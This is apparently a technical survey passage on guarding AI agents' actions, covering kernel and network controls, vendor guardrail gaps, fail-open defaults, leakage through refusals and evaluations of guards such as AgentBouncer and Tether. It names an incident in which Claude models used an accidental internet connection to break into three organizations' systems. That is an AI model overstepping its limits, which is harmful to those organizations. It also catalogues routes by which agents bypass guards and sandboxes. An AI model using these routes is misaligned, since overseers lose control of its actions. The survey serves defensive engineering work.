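The kernel control was ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to catch actions that tool-call guards miss, such as a script that commits code to a project. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one message sent over UDP, a simple network protocol.

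This doesn't contradict the 13 paths in the first table. That figure is a limit for any control in the kernel, while an actual control covers only the events it monitors. Zheng and colleagues promise that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook, a point where the kernel passes events to the control. No hook in the test covered the tool calls, and the researchers attribute the missed UDP message to a documented gap in the hooks.

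Even an event that reaches a hook may not match the rule meant for it. A rule against running Git, the standard program for saving versions of code, doesn't match another program that does the same job. The other program's network connections and file writes remain visible, but the developer has to write rules for those too.

OpenClaw gave the same counts as Pi with a plain gateway, and two types of processor gave the same counts for the placements tested on both. ActPlane was harder to deploy because it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tested.

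### What combining controls adds

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system didn't increase the number of actions checked. The permission system already checked all seven tool calls, and the other eight actions still took effect without a check. The gateway provided more information about the HTTP calls because it could read the requests.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls outside the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is right for the five paths that all these controls miss, because combining controls can't catch an action that passes through none of them. But the conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because the network filter in the second table prevented two direct connections that the permission system missed. An organization that used both would be safer than one that used only permissions.

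The derived outcomes are also odd for one path, in which a function inside the harness calls a tool server. With a gateway alone, the outcome depends on the setup, but when the permission system is added, the path counts as bypassed. It isn't clear why adding permissions would stop the gateway from receiving a call routed through it.

Combining the permission system with a kernel control looks much more useful. In the tests, the permission system checked the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the permission system missed, so together they should check 14 of the 15, all but the UDP message. Toyoda and colleagues recommend such a combination but didn't test one.

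### How far the measurements go

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, local tool calls through pipes, the harness's own operations, and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths come from analysis. Those 11 include four of the five paths that bypass every control outside the kernel, so the finding about those five is mostly a prediction.

The counts are also weak evidence about real agents. An agent that only looks up orders and pays refunds might use tool calls for everything, while a coding agent may do most of its work in scripts. Because no model chose the actions, the tests don't show how often an agent would take an unchecked path, by accident or on purpose.

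A guard can check an action and still make the wrong decision. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's automatic approval mode checked and allowed. Each command was exactly what the user had asked for, but one ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The damage was hidden inside the programs that the commands started.

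The paper's own approval system, CAPER, uses a report of what a command does in a sandbox. The report showed the overwritten file and the shrinking database, so CAPER blocked both commands and gave the reason. The agent then completed both tasks safely. In the first, it copied the files itself, and in the second, it backed up the database and ran only the necessary script.

### Gaps that vendors document

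Vendors' manuals describe similar gaps. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the tool guardrails in the company's Agents SDK don't cover hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's servers, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. The Japanese version of the guide from May 2026, *ガードレール*, also lists handoffs, in which one agent passes the work to another, as not covered. The SDK presents a handoff to the model as a tool but runs it through separate code.

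A guardrail on the shop's refund tool would therefore check every call to that tool, but not a payment made through the shell tool. It also couldn't stop a reception agent from handing a suspicious customer to the refund agent.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a hook that runs before tool calls. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes it as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. As of May 2026, the hook caught only simple shell calls and didn't cover web searches.

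Claude Code has a comparable gap in its file rules. A rule against editing a folder blocks Claude Code's file tools and the shell commands it recognizes as writing there, but Anthropic warns that a script that opens the files itself can still write to the folder. A developer could also easily leave a folder unprotected without realizing it by writing the path rule for "Write", which matches no calls, instead of "Edit", which covers all the built-in tools that write files.

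Claude Code's sandbox covers scripts, because its limits also apply to every process that a shell command starts. But according to Anthropic, the file tools, local tool servers and hooks run outside it. A sandbox setting that blocks reading a file doesn't stop the built-in file tool from reading it, and the sandbox's list of allowed web domains doesn't limit the built-in tool for fetching pages. A developer who wants to protect a folder from both shell commands and the built-in file tools needs a permission rule as well as a sandbox setting.

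Some shell commands can run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, Claude Code may retry the command outside, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry without a prompt. Developers can turn off these retries. They can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox, but a broad exemption may let the agent write a script and then run it without restrictions.

Other frameworks have a point where a guard could check calls, but include no guard by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the default setups of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them leave the developer to decide whether a particular call is authorized. In a test with a simulated payment system, an unauthorized payout went through without a guard, and an added guard refused the same call. Giving the shop's assistant a refund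 tool lets it request refunds, but someone still has to write the guard that decides which requests to approve.

HOL, which makes a guard for coding agents, publishes a list of what its product doesn't cover, called the *Non-coverage contract*. The gaps include file edits that Codex applies without a tool call. This list is more useful to a buyer than a general promise of protection, and guardscope can be used to test it, since anyone can repeat a run with the same software versions.

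### Removing the other routes

The simplest remedy is to remove tools that the agent doesn't need. The refund assistant has to look up orders and request refunds, and neither task requires a shell. Without one, it can't ask the harness to run a script that connects to the payment service, keeps running in the background or schedules a job for later. Claude Code lets developers hide a built-in tool from the model, which is safer than trying to write a rule for every harmful use of it.

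A coding agent usually needs a shell, but the developer can still keep valuable credentials out of its reach. If only the gateway holds the key to the payment service, a script the agent runs can contact the service but can't pay anyone. He and Yu's broker for cloud changes works the same way.

Another option is to put the whole agent inside one boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes several ways to do this, including containers, virtual machines and a program called the sandbox runtime. All of them restrict Claude Code's file tools, local tool servers and hooks along with its shell commands.

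Such a boundary can also catch a developer's oversight. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, the external gate built by Khan, the tool bypasses the gate unnoticed. Khan's remedy is to have the kernel refuse outside network connections from the tools' processes, so the forgotten tool fails and somebody has to fix it. Blocking these connections doesn't cover effects through shared files, shared memory or communication between programs on the same machine, which need their own restrictions.

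### Denying outbound traffic by default

A network filter can block every outbound connection except those on a short list. In guardscope's terms, this changes a direct connection from "bypassed" to "prevented". The filter can do this without interpreting the agent's request or classifying it as harmful.

According to OpenAI, as of March 2026 the standard sandbox for local use of Codex blocked network access unless the user enabled it. Anthropic supplies an example container for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks unapproved destinations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's own computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

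The list of exceptions has to specify which programs may connect. If every program on the shop's machine can reach the payment service, both the harness and any script that gets hold of the key can pay refunds. It is better to let only the gateway connect to the payment service, and let the agent's programs connect only to the gateway. Data that the agent can read could still leak through any permitted destination.

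The filter should also cover connections within the machine. A script that can't reach the internet directly may be able to connect through a local helper, which is one of the five paths that bypass every control outside the kernel. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's network settings block local and private-network destinations by default, along with Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same computer.

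Network restrictions depend on file restrictions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted file access could escape its sandbox and regain network access, while an agent with unrestricted network access could send out secret keys. For example, a sandboxed session that can edit Claude Code's configuration could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. The sandbox runtime blocks some of these edits by default, but the developer has to block others.

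### Proving that the block works before a run

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration that year connected supposedly isolated test machines to the internet, and Claude models used the connection to break into three organizations' systems. Anthropic has since asked outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, except for a connection to the model itself, and to verify the block before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

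guardscope has a simpler readiness test. Before each run, it sends an action that the policy must refuse. The run starts only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in the records. Toyoda and colleagues require this because a control's software can be running before it enforces anything. In their experiments, starting too early would produce false reports of bypassed actions. In a shop, it could let through real refunds.

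If the sandbox runtime's usual settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, using its built-in restrictions. Anthropic therefore tells users not to treat starting without an error as proof that their settings loaded.

The test also has to follow the same route as the agent's actions. To test Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run a few commands, one of which tries to create a file where the sandbox should forbid it. Typing the commands into Claude Code yourself isn't a valid test, because commands entered that way usually run outside the sandbox.

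One refusal shows only that one route is blocked, so the shop's developer should try a forbidden refund through the refund tool, through a sub-agent and, if the assistant can run scripts, through a script. These tests should use a test account so that no money moves. The guard should refuse the first two attempts, and the network filter should block the third. The developer should also try a permitted refund, because a system with a broken connection to the payment service would pass every test in which the refund is supposed to fail.

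On Linux, the sandbox runtime decides at launch which sensitive files to protect, so it doesn't protect copies that appear later, when the agent downloads a new project. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything an unattended session created.

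## When a check fails, stalls or refuses

Even if every refund reaches the shop's checks, a check may crash, take too long, or refuse the refund. After a crash, the harness must either continue with the remaining checks or stop. A delay makes the results of earlier checks out of date. A refusal gives the agent new information and can change what it requests next.

### What happens when a check crashes

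When a check returns no result, the harness can fail closed (refuse the call) or fail open (continue as if the check had passed). If it fails open, the other checks still apply. For example, if the shop's fraud classifier crashes on a $60 refund, the refund must still pass the $100 limit and the budget check, but it can go through even if it is fraudulent.

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which is separate from its Agents SDK, adds checks to language model calls and fails open by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives the example of a check with an invalid model name. The check can't run, so the library reports no violation and continues. This was the default in both 2025 and February 2026. Developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead. A check that runs and finds a violation blocks by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*.

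OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure". "Fail-safe" is an unfortunate name for the default, because Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" refuse anything not explicitly allowed.

Worse, a crashed check returns the same result as a clean pass, so a misspelled model name could switch off the shop's fraud check for months before anyone noticed. A similar library from the software company Mend also continues by default, but Mend's *error handling* describes a separate marker for checks that failed to run. An application can read this marker and hold refunds while letting order lookups continue.

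Claude Code's hooks also fail open by default. A hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2. Other error codes don't block it, and a crashing script usually exits with code 1, so the call goes on to the next step. Suppose the shop's developer puts the $100 limit in a hook, and the hook crashes on any amount written with a comma. It works for $60 and $900, but a $1,200 refund gets past it. According to claude.nagdy.me, an unofficial guide, versions from 2.1.295 have a setting that blocks the action when a hook fails.

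Sometimes a whole set of rules fails at once. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that before version 2.1.101, one unrecognized hook name could make Claude Code ignore an entire settings file. Version 2.1.94 added a warning to the VS Code extension for settings files that it can't read, because the permission rules in them don't apply. Companies that want stricter behavior can use separate options to make Claude Code exit at startup if its sandbox can't start or if it can't fetch the company's latest settings.

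### The case for failing open and the case against

The argument for failing open is that most calls are legitimate. Suppose the fraud classifier crashes on 50 of the shop's 10,000 refund requests, and 1% of requests are fraudulent. If the crashes are random, failing open lets through an average of half a fraudulent request, while failing closed turns away 49 or 50 honest customers. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let calls through when one of their airline checks crashed, so that bugs in the checks wouldn't block legitimate work.

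But crashes may not be random. If a fraudster finds a request that crashes the classifier, most of the 50 unchecked requests may be fraudulent. An outage is also worse than scattered crashes, because every refund goes unchecked until someone restores the classifier.

The choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let f be the chance that an unchecked request is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, and D the cost of turning away an honest customer. Failing closed is better when

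f × L > (1 − f) × D.

With f at 1% and D at $5, the right-hand side is $4.95. Failing open costs less for a $60 refund, which has an expected loss of $0.60, but failing closed costs less for a $900 refund, which has an expected loss of $9. If attackers can cause the crashes, f may be close to 1, and the shop should refuse both refunds.

The halt check should fail closed for anything that can't be undone, since someone may have already stopped the agent. He and Yu's broker fails closed when it loses contact with the central service. A budget check for payments should fail closed too, because if the harness can't record a reservation, it will check the next refund against a balance that is too high. For order lookups, the shop could reasonably let the lookup go ahead when the fraud check fails, and log the failure.

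When a check fails closed, the harness can send the blocked request to a supervisor instead of rejecting it permanently. This works for occasional crashes, but an outage could send the supervisor hundreds of requests at once.

### When a refusal turned into a question

If a permission check can't fully analyze a request, asking the user is a reasonable fallback unless a deny rule forbids the action. In that case, asking weakens the rule, because a user tired of prompts may approve anything.

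In April 2026, Anthropic fixed three faults in Claude Code that weakened denials. Version 2.1.90 fixed a fallback that weakened deny rules when Claude Code couldn't parse a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. Version 2.1.98 fixed a fault that made Claude Code prompt the user about some multi-part commands that a deny rule should have blocked. Version 2.1.101 fixed a fault that let a hook's "ask" result turn a denial into a prompt.

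A later change made the fallback stricter. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that certain malformed commands that Claude Code might otherwise have allowed now always require approval. Failing to understand a command should never make the outcome more permissive, so an uncertain check can replace an "allow" with a request for approval but must not relax a denial.

### Why exact checks usually run first

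Running rule lookups first shortens the average wait. It also leaves fewer opportunities for a stall, because calls the rules refuse never reach the language model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Shield to Target* that hostile content can greatly slow guards that use language models.

Ray recommends exact checks wherever a rule can settle the question, as with spending caps, authentication and rate limits. Questions such as whether an email contains personal information need a model, whose answer can change with the wording of the text it reads. The result of a spending cap check depends only on the recipient, amount, date and running total.

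Ray measured this weakness by adding a short, false claim of prior approval to 35 forbidden instructions. For eight of the eleven models tested as judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The results for the other three were inconclusive. The models judged written instructions rather than real tool calls, and Ray tried only one wording at one threshold, so the figures may differ in a working agent. A cap on the refund amount doesn't have this weakness.

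Running the exact check first doesn't protect the model from requests that satisfy every rule. A fraudster can ask for $60 from a shop with a $100 limit, and the request will still reach the classifier.

### What a timeout should do

Without a time limit, one stalled check can hold up a refund indefinitely. With a limit, the harness must either allow or refuse the call when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues point out that failing open at the limit lets attackers bypass the guard, while failing closed denies service to legitimate users. The harness should therefore treat a timeout like a crash, refusing a large refund but perhaps letting an order lookup continue.

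The time limit on each check should allow for normal delays. If the fraud classifier answers 99% of requests within two seconds, a two-second limit would time out on one request in a hundred even when nothing is wrong. Five seconds might be reasonable. The whole sequence needs a limit too, because six checks of five seconds each could keep a customer waiting for half a minute.

An "allow" that arrives after the time limit should have no effect. Otherwise, the agent might tell the customer that the refund had failed, and the shop might then pay it. Each timer must also apply to only one call. In version 2.1.113, Anthropic fixed a fault in which a message about one tool call could switch off the timer for another. Those timers were for tools, but a guard's timers could fail the same way.

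A supervisor can't be expected to answer within five seconds, so human approval needs a pause instead of a short timeout. Since version 2.1.89, a Claude Code hook can return "defer" in an unattended session, which pauses the session at the tool call. When someone resumes the session, the hook runs again and can use current information.

### What a refusal tells the agent

After a refusal, most harnesses let the agent continue. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library blocks a forbidden tool call and lets the agent explain the problem to the user, with an option to halt the run instead. Claude Code passes a blocking hook's message back to the model. Explaining a refusal to the agent can help it correct its request, but can also reveal something it wasn't supposed to know.

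Suppose a fraudster asks the shop's assistant about order numbers that aren't theirs. If the harness first checks whether an order exists, it returns "no such order" for some numbers and "not your order" for others, revealing which numbers are real. If it first compares the number with the fraudster's own orders, it can return the same refusal in both cases.

The first check to refuse determines what the agent learns. A budget check might return a message that the shop has only $20 left for refunds today. If this check runs before the permission check, someone with no right to a refund can find out the balance. This is another reason to check permission before the budget.

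Even an unexplained refusal gives away information, so vague messages only reduce the problem. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities. The shop should therefore limit repeated refusals as well as the detail in each message.

Chinaei studies attacks that make deliberate use of refusals, which the paper calls "causality laundering". Such an attack meets four conditions:

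- The guard refuses an action.
- The agent later does something with an outside effect, such as sending an email.
- No data from the refused action reached the later one through a tool's results.
- The later action would have been different without the refused attempt or the knowledge that it had failed.

A guard may stop an agent from reading an employee's salary record, but the refusal confirms that the record exists. If the agent then emails this fact to an outsider, it has leaked information without reading the record. A guard that only tracks data returned by successful calls can't connect the email to the refusal.

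### Keeping a record of refusals

Chinaei's monitor, ARM, adds refused calls to a graph of everything the agent has done. The graph also contains successful calls, the data they returned and the individual fields in that data. Links show which call produced each item and which later calls used it.

When ARM refuses a call, it records the call and the reason. It links this record to the agent's next call, because the refusal may have influenced that call. Before allowing a call, ARM looks for any path to it that includes such a link, and refuses the call if it finds one.

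This can block ordinary work. Suppose the shop's assistant requests a $150 refund and is told that refunds over $100 need a supervisor. It should then ask the supervisor, but ARM would refuse that call because it follows a refusal. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block harmless calls, and explains that it can't observe whether the earlier refusal influenced the model.

Followed exactly, the published algorithm would block even more. ARM records the second refusal too and links it to the third call, so one mistake could block everything the agent does afterwards. But Chinaei says that ARM can miss leaks that pass through several later calls, which wouldn't happen if it blocked all of them, so the prototype presumably doesn't link every refusal to the next call.

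Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios, only one of which involved information from a refusal. In the second, untrusted data passed through an intermediate tool, and in the third, a contact record had a trusted name but an untrusted email address. ARM blocked all three attacks, while a deliberately simple monitor that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none.

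The comparison shows that the extra links can catch attacks that a simple history misses. It doesn't measure how often ARM would block honest work, and Chinaei leaves larger tests with current agents to future research. For the shop, it seems better to treat a refusal as a reason for closer scrutiny. After refusing a refund, the harness could still let the agent contact a supervisor but hold messages to anyone outside the shop.

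### Why tests without blocking can mislead

Developers often test a guard by recording an agent's actions without it and then checking which ones the guard would have blocked. This assumes that the agent would act the same way with the guard on. Ray shows that the assumption can fail even with perfect records of the unguarded agent.

Ray's proof compares two agents that each take two actions. The first action is a violation with probability q. The guard gives every action the same score, so it can't distinguish violations from harmless actions. If the guard allows the first action, neither agent does anything harmful next, so the agents look identical in every test where the guard blocks nothing.

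They differ only when the guard blocks the first action. Agent A's next action is then always harmless, while agent B's is a violation with probability p. To prevent every violation, the guard has to block both agents' first actions, but it also has to block B's second action. The average number of harmless actions it blocks is

1 − q for A, and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B.

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. Developers can't tell which agent they have from unguarded runs, however much data they collect, so they have to switch the guard on and observe what the agent does next.

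Ray then did this on AgentDojo with an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. Each of 949 runs combined an ordinary task with an attempted attack. The guard used either a 3-billion-parameter or a 7-billion-parameter model as its judge, and the smaller one ran at a stricter threshold:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks, of 949 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
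| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge clearly reduced attacks, but only by blocking more than three-quarters of all calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a guard, it cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

To test whether the guards also caused some attacks to succeed, Ray reran 389 combinations of task and attack under each setup. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when the guard was off, and 5 only when it was on. With the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard as evidence that blocking one action led the agent into another harmful one.

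This conclusion is plausible but too strong. The agent without a guard fell for 45 attacks on these combinations in the first experiment and 38 in the rerun, so results varied even when nothing changed. Some of the 5 and 22 attacks may reflect the same variation. Running the unguarded agent twice and comparing the paired results would show how much identical runs differ.

Test scores were also a poor guide to how well another judge would protect an agent. Ray scored 23 judges on 132 written instructions, and none was detectably better than Gemma-2-9B. But when Gemma guarded a running agent, none of its three thresholds significantly reduced successful attacks. On the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. Changes in the agent's behavior may not be the only reason the test scores were a poor guide, because the written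 instructions lacked the context of real calls.

Keeping a record of earlier decisions can help a guard deal with these changes. In a two-step example, Ray compared guards that let a violation through in at most 5% of runs. On average, the best guard that kept a record of the first step blocked 0.551 harmless actions per run, compared with 0.863 for one that used only the current score and step number and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. The example uses invented probabilities, but its results suggest that a record of refusals is useful even without ARM's blanket rule.

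### Refusals that saved the task

Reddy and colleagues found a case where refusals helped agents finish their work. They used the airline tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, whose tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. An agent can cancel a booking it should have left alone, get a normal confirmation and tell the customer it went well. The benchmark then counts the task as a failure because the booking is wrong.

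In 78% of the failures of an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so the agent had no warning that it needed to fix anything. If a check refuses a change to a booking before it is made, the booking stays intact and the agent can still look for a permitted solution.

The researchers added four checks, each a short piece of code that reads the proposed call and the current database:

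- A cancellation has to meet the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- A baggage change has to follow the allowance and price rules.
- The number of passengers on a booking can't change.
- The agent has to read a record before changing it.

None of the checks uses a language model or changes the database. They run in a fixed order, and the agent reads the reason for the first refusal.

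With the checks, the success rate across 50 tasks with five attempts each rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with 15 fresh attempts per task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks, up from 8% without the checks.

Of the 31 additional successes, 25 came from the 26 tasks where a check refused something, as one would expect if the refusals caused the improvement. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

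A fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same call can still be wrong. The researchers compared refused calls with the benchmark's reference solutions and found that all 161 refusals by the cancellation check were correct. However, 40 of the baggage check's 42 refusals were wrong because they blocked changes that the correct solution required. When the researchers removed one check at a time, only removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate.

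The cancellation check was especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, where the customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation, agents with the checks responded correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The check used the booking record, so the lie did not affect it.

With GPT-5.2, a stronger but no longer current model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The researchers ran only five attempts per task and didn't repeat the experiment. Results on three tasks got worse after a check refused a call, which suggests that checks chosen for one model can block too much with another.

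An agent may not recover even when a check correctly refuses its action. On one task, the GPT-4o-mini agent kept triggering the same refusal and failed all five attempts. A limit on repeated refusals would have ended the loop sooner, but someone would still have had to help the customer.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the blocks and how much from the explanations. Every refusal included a reason, and Reddy and colleagues didn't compare detailed reasons with a plain "no". They also didn't test whether repeating the rules forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The second experiment used new attempts at the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how the checks would do on tasks their developers hadn't seen.

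The checks made no clear difference on eight retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop within the range of chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made the added checks block corrected requests the tools would have accepted. If the shop's payment service already refuses to refund more than the original price, copying that rule into the harness adds little and creates another place for mistakes.

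## One enforcement point or several

The shop could keep all its checks in the harness, or spread them over the harness, the operating system, the network and the payment service. A second copy of a rule is another place for mistakes, but it can block a refund that the first copy wrongly allowed.

### The case for one

When the harness is the only enforcement point, a developer can work out what happens to any refund by reading one sequence of halt, permission and budget checks. If a gateway also runs its own checks, it may refuse a refund that the harness has already charged to the budget, even though each layer runs its checks in a sensible order.

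A single enforcement point also keeps a single log, so an investigator doesn't have to match the harness's record of a refund with the gateway's. It also prevents conflicting decisions between layers. Only one piece of software has to be verified, which makes it easier to meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyze.

Tallam (2026) adds in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that layers that decide separately can together allow a violation. Companies usually have separate controls for networks, identities, devices and data. Suppose an agent reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary to someone outside the company. The rules may permit each step, so a control that checks one step at a time would allow all three.

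Tallam therefore has a central component make every decision, using the agent's plan, the session's history and the chain of people and agents that gave the agent its authority. The network, identity, device and data controls carry out the decision and report whether they succeeded. This design keeps most of the advantages above because it has one decision point, but its four enforcement points mean it doesn't rely on any single one. Tallam built the decision engine, which takes less than ten microseconds per decision, but hasn't tested the whole design with a live agent. The design assumes that nobody can compromise the central component.

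### The case for several

The main argument for several layers is that an action's meaning and its effects are visible at different layers. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a malicious tool called validate_patch, which checks a code change as described but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. A guard on tool calls receives only a harmless-looking request to check a change. A guard in the operating system receives the request to delete the file, but on its own it cannot determine whether the user asked for the deletion.

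With several enforcement points, one can fail without letting a forbidden action through. If the hook with the shop's $100 limit crashes and fails open, a second limit at the payment service still stops the refund.

A second layer helps only if it receives actions that bypass the first layer or catches mistakes that the first layer misses. Toyoda and colleagues found that combining controls outside the kernel added information but no coverage.

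### How much a second layer adds

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful calls and wrongly block 2% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful calls. They also wrongly block 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of harmless calls, because either layer can block a call. If they always make the same mistakes, they miss 10% and wrongly block 2%, as one layer would.

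Most real pairs probably fall between these cases. Let m be the share of harmful calls that each layer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of harmful calls that gets past both layers is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If each layer misses 10% of the actions it should block (m) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, both layers miss 5.5% of those actions, so the second layer prevents only half as many misses as an independent one would.

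| Layers | Harmful calls missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 2% |
| Two, mistakes never coincide | 0% | 4% |
| Two, mistakes independent | 1% | 3.96% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.98% |
| Two, mistakes always coincide | 10% | 2% |

As with Ray's bounds for two classifiers, the order of fixed, read-only checks doesn't change these figures.

Because most calls are harmless, a second layer can add more wrong refusals than catches. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 refund requests, of which 100 are fraudulent. One layer misses 10 frauds and turns away 198 honest customers. An independent second layer stops 9 more frauds but turns away another 194 honest customers. If turning a customer away costs the shop $5, those extra refusals cost $970. The second layer is worth having if the frauds are for $900 each, but not if they are for $60.

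It is also hard to make the checks independent. Two classifiers built on the same model are likely to misread the same requests, and a fraudster who can keep trying will eventually find wording that gets past both.

### AgentBouncer checks system calls

Joos and Pradel published AgentBouncer, a guard for coding agents, in November 2026. It checks system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The kernel holds each call until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. Fixed rules and remembered decisions settle nearly all calls. For the rest, a language model judges whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. The model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for making it, so it has information about both the action's meaning and its effects. For web requests, a proxy supplies the address and content.

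Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks, each attached to a real programming task. The attacks used injected instructions, malicious tools, planted scripts or sabotaged projects. AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks with the guard and 71.47% without it, and the guard caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. The average task took 60 seconds without the guard. The guard added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task.

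The results for malicious tools show the value of checking below the level of the tool call. AgentBouncer, which does this, let through 7.06% of these attacks. Drift, a defense that compares tool calls with a plan, stopped none. A version of the safety classifier Llama Guard that checked each tool call let through 12.94%, but it refused so many harmless calls that the agent completed only 1.18% of its tasks when not under attack.

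AgentBouncer's model doesn't receive the text that a program writes to a file. This is one reason 5 of 20 attacks succeeded in adding malicious code to a file that runs whenever the user opens a command line. Adding a line to that file can be legitimate, so the write alone doesn't reveal an attack. AgentBouncer can also miss harm that happens after the agent has finished, such as when another system runs code the agent left behind.

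The fixed rules and remembered decisions make the design practical. An average task required 28,167 decisions, of which the language model made only 7.8. Sending them all to the model would have cost about $13 per task and taken 25.5 hours.

### Tether follows data from step to step

In AgentBouncer, a language model makes the final decision, and nobody can fully verify a language model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, uses system calls as well but applies fixed rules to make the decision. It runs each shell command on a temporary layer over the file system and translates the command's system calls into simpler actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules allow these actions, it makes the file changes permanent. Like *Kairos*, it holds outgoing requests until it has decided whether to allow them.

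Tether also labels data and carries the labels over when the data is copied. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report but not a list of the company's servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list into it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying the list made the report sensitive. A guard that looked only at the command would receive the same text both times.

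The researchers replayed recorded coding-agent sessions from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attack sessions and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). On the same sessions, Claude Code's automatic approval mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless sessions.

The perfect score depends heavily on what the evaluation excluded. Sistla and colleagues left out sessions with background processes or database operations, because Tether can block these operations outright but can't follow them in detail. They also left out attacks that are harmful only because of their content, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent may edit. They estimate that 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to judge the content. They refined their rules on sessions from the benchmarks,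 so Tether might do worse on new tasks. They say that recording system calls slowed their experiments considerably, but give no figure.

### Checks inside the tools

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. A program first analyzes each tool's code and lists the effects the tool could have, such as writing files or using the network. When the agent requests the tool, a policy check on the user's side compares this list with what the current task permits. Small sandboxes inside the tool then check each effect just before it happens, when the actual file or web address is known. The code analysis also verifies that the tool's developer used the sandboxes correctly.

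The evaluation used three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, the agent publishes a project whose settings file contains a secret key only in the harmful version. A single sandbox around all the tools, with fixed rules, missed two of the three harmful versions and blocked one harmless one. Code analysis without the sandboxes caught all three harmful versions but also blocked a harmless one. Only the combination of code analysis and sandboxes handled all six cases correctly.

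This is the most direct comparison here of separate layers with a combination, but six hand-picked cases can't show how often the combination fails. The researchers also assumed that a suitable policy was available for each request, and they report no timings. Their code analysis can't follow what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services. The sandboxes can limit which sites a tool contacts but not what it does there, so they can't distinguish reading a post from publishing one.

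### SARC spreads checks over time

*SARC* (Besanson, May 2026) describes four enforcement points. A gate examines the proposed action and its arguments before it runs. A monitor can interrupt the action while it runs, for example if its cost keeps growing. An auditor compares the situation before and after the action, which is too late to prevent that action but can prevent the next one. The fourth point sends doubtful cases to a person.

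Besanson tested this in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, run 50 times. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, and the system was supposed to slow down once spending reached €475,000 in 24 hours. When checks ran only after each purchase, 26.8 unapproved large orders went through on average. SARC let none through, but neither did an ordinary policy engine that checked orders beforehand.

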